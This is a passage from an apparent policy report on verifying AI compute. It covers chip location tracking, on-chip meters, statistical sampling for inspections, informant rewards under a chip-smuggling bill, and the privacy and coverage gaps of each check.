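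Eastland describes the act as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on chips sent abroad. The choice between the two matters because a signed reply from the chip is independent evidence, while an inventory that the owner prepares is only another statement by the owner. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier objected that tracking was untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia's own requirement has since weakened that objection.

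The act would cover only chips that leave the United States, so New York could not use it to learn how many chips a developer runs in Virginia or what the developer uses them for.

### Counting operations on the chip

A meter on the chip would settle disputes over utilisation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. Engineers designed them to find faults, and the owner's software can access them, so they would help more with a cooperative cloud provider than with a dishonest one.

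A more secure design would put thousands of small security circuits on each chip. Each circuit would subtract the work done from an allowance and stop part of the chip when the allowance ran out. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. In another design, a separate processor in a tamper-proof case would monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip.

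Neither is ready. The paper cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have the feature. If manufacturers started at the beginning of 2027, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and 2035.

Meters would expose a filing agent who invents a low utilisation figure, or an auditor who accepts one. But a total from 10,000 chips does not show how much of the work went into one model. To show that, the developer could save copies of the model at intervals during training and keep a record of the data used. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of training and check whether it leads from one saved copy to the next. Researchers have proposed several versions of this method, but it also needs more work before a regulator could rely on it.

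### How many chips must an inspector check?

Physical inspections can be done with existing technology, but they require many people. Suppose a register contains 5,000 sites and each team of inspectors can visit 100 a year. Ten teams would take five years to visit every site once, and many of the chips would have moved by then.

Inside a site, the inspectors do not have to check every chip. If a share f of the registered chips is missing and they choose n serial numbers at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is about

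1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of the chips are missing, inspectors who check a random sample of 30 have a 96% chance of finding at least one gap. If only 1% are missing, they need a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance. The inspectors must choose which chips to check and confirm each one's identity from the chip itself. Otherwise they could be shown "dummy" servers like those described in the Super Micro indictment, or rely on people who have agreed to mislead the authorities, as prosecutors allege in Operation Gatekeeper.

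Matching records can help the authority decide which sites to visit. Chile's tax office writes each year to the roughly 50,000 taxpayers whose returns differ most from other records. A compute authority could similarly visit the sites with the largest unexplained differences between their registrations and other records. It should also visit some sites at random, because a careful evader will make the records agree.

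Inspectors also need protection from the companies they investigate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department then took over the case. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The sequence does not prove interference, but a public record of such contacts would make interference easier to detect or rule out.

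### Paying insiders to talk

An employee can reveal things that meters don't record, such as who gives the orders at a front company. VoxDev summarises research finding that conspiracies become harder for firms to maintain as more employees and business partners are involved. If each of 200 people who knew about a hidden training run had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%, compared with 5% if only five people knew. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only a guide, but they suggest that informants are more useful against a large developer than against a small front.

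The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports, and sent it to the House. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an informant whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected. BIS would have to start a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not fire or harass the person who made it.

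Such rewards depend on the size of the fine. A $100 million export penalty would bring the informant $10 million to $30 million. If New York copied the scheme, a full year of its $1,000 daily penalties would bring the informant at most $109,500, which may not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career. A front company with no assets might pay no fine, so the informant would get nothing. A minimum payment from public funds would fix that, though it might attract more false reports.

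### Which intermediaries each check exposes

The readiness column follows *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, apart from the entry on informants.

| Check | Readiness in 2026 | Exposes | Leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and register | Trade data usable now; register near-term | Distributors and front companies whose chips disappear | Tenants and remote users |
| Location verification | Near-term in software | Hardware resellers that move chips abroad | Cloud resellers and their customers |
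| Electricity use | Usable now for rough estimates | Data centre operators that understate their hardware | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Cloud bills | Usable now | Developers and filing agents that understate chip-hours | Customers behind a reseller; privately owned chips |
| Measurement on the chip | Needs research | Agents and auditors that understate utilisation | Who ordered the model |
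| Physical inspection | Usable now | Operators with missing chips; auditors who never looked | Remote users and hidden owners |
| Rewards for informants | US bill on chip exports passed by the Senate | Fronts, nominees and bribed auditors | Schemes with few insiders |

Only informants regularly reveal the person behind a front company. The authority can use cloud bills to identify a reseller's customers, or to detect a training run split among several providers, only if it combines records from different companies. Even then, a customer it identifies might be a front.

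### What the records cost

The number of chip-hours a developer reserves is a business secret, because a rival could use it to estimate the size of the developer's next model and perhaps its launch date. An authority that collected these figures for every developer would hold valuable data that it had to protect from theft. It could reduce the risk by asking for ranges and requesting exact totals only when the records disagree.

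Customers lose some privacy as well. Nvidia's software can collect how busy each chip is and how it uses memory, even though a location check needs neither. A foreign cloud company may not want its supplier to know how much spare capacity it has, and a hospital may not want anyone to study its computing patterns. The law could limit each check to the data it needs and set a date for deleting that data.

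Chips sold before a register begins are another gap. Nvidia's software does not cover the older A100, although Tom's Hardware reports that investigators found A100s among restricted chips moving through Southeast Asia. The authority could ask owners to register old chips without a penalty for past failures, but smugglers would have little reason to accept. The gap would shrink over time. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip entered the register, unregistered chips would fall to an eighth of the total after three years, even if none of them broke.

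As long as a country outside the scheme needs foreign chips, sellers can make registration and location checks a condition of sale. A country that makes its own chips can refuse these conditions, and it may also refuse foreign chips that another government could disable remotely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. Outsiders could then estimate how much power the site uses, but they would not know what was running there or for whom.
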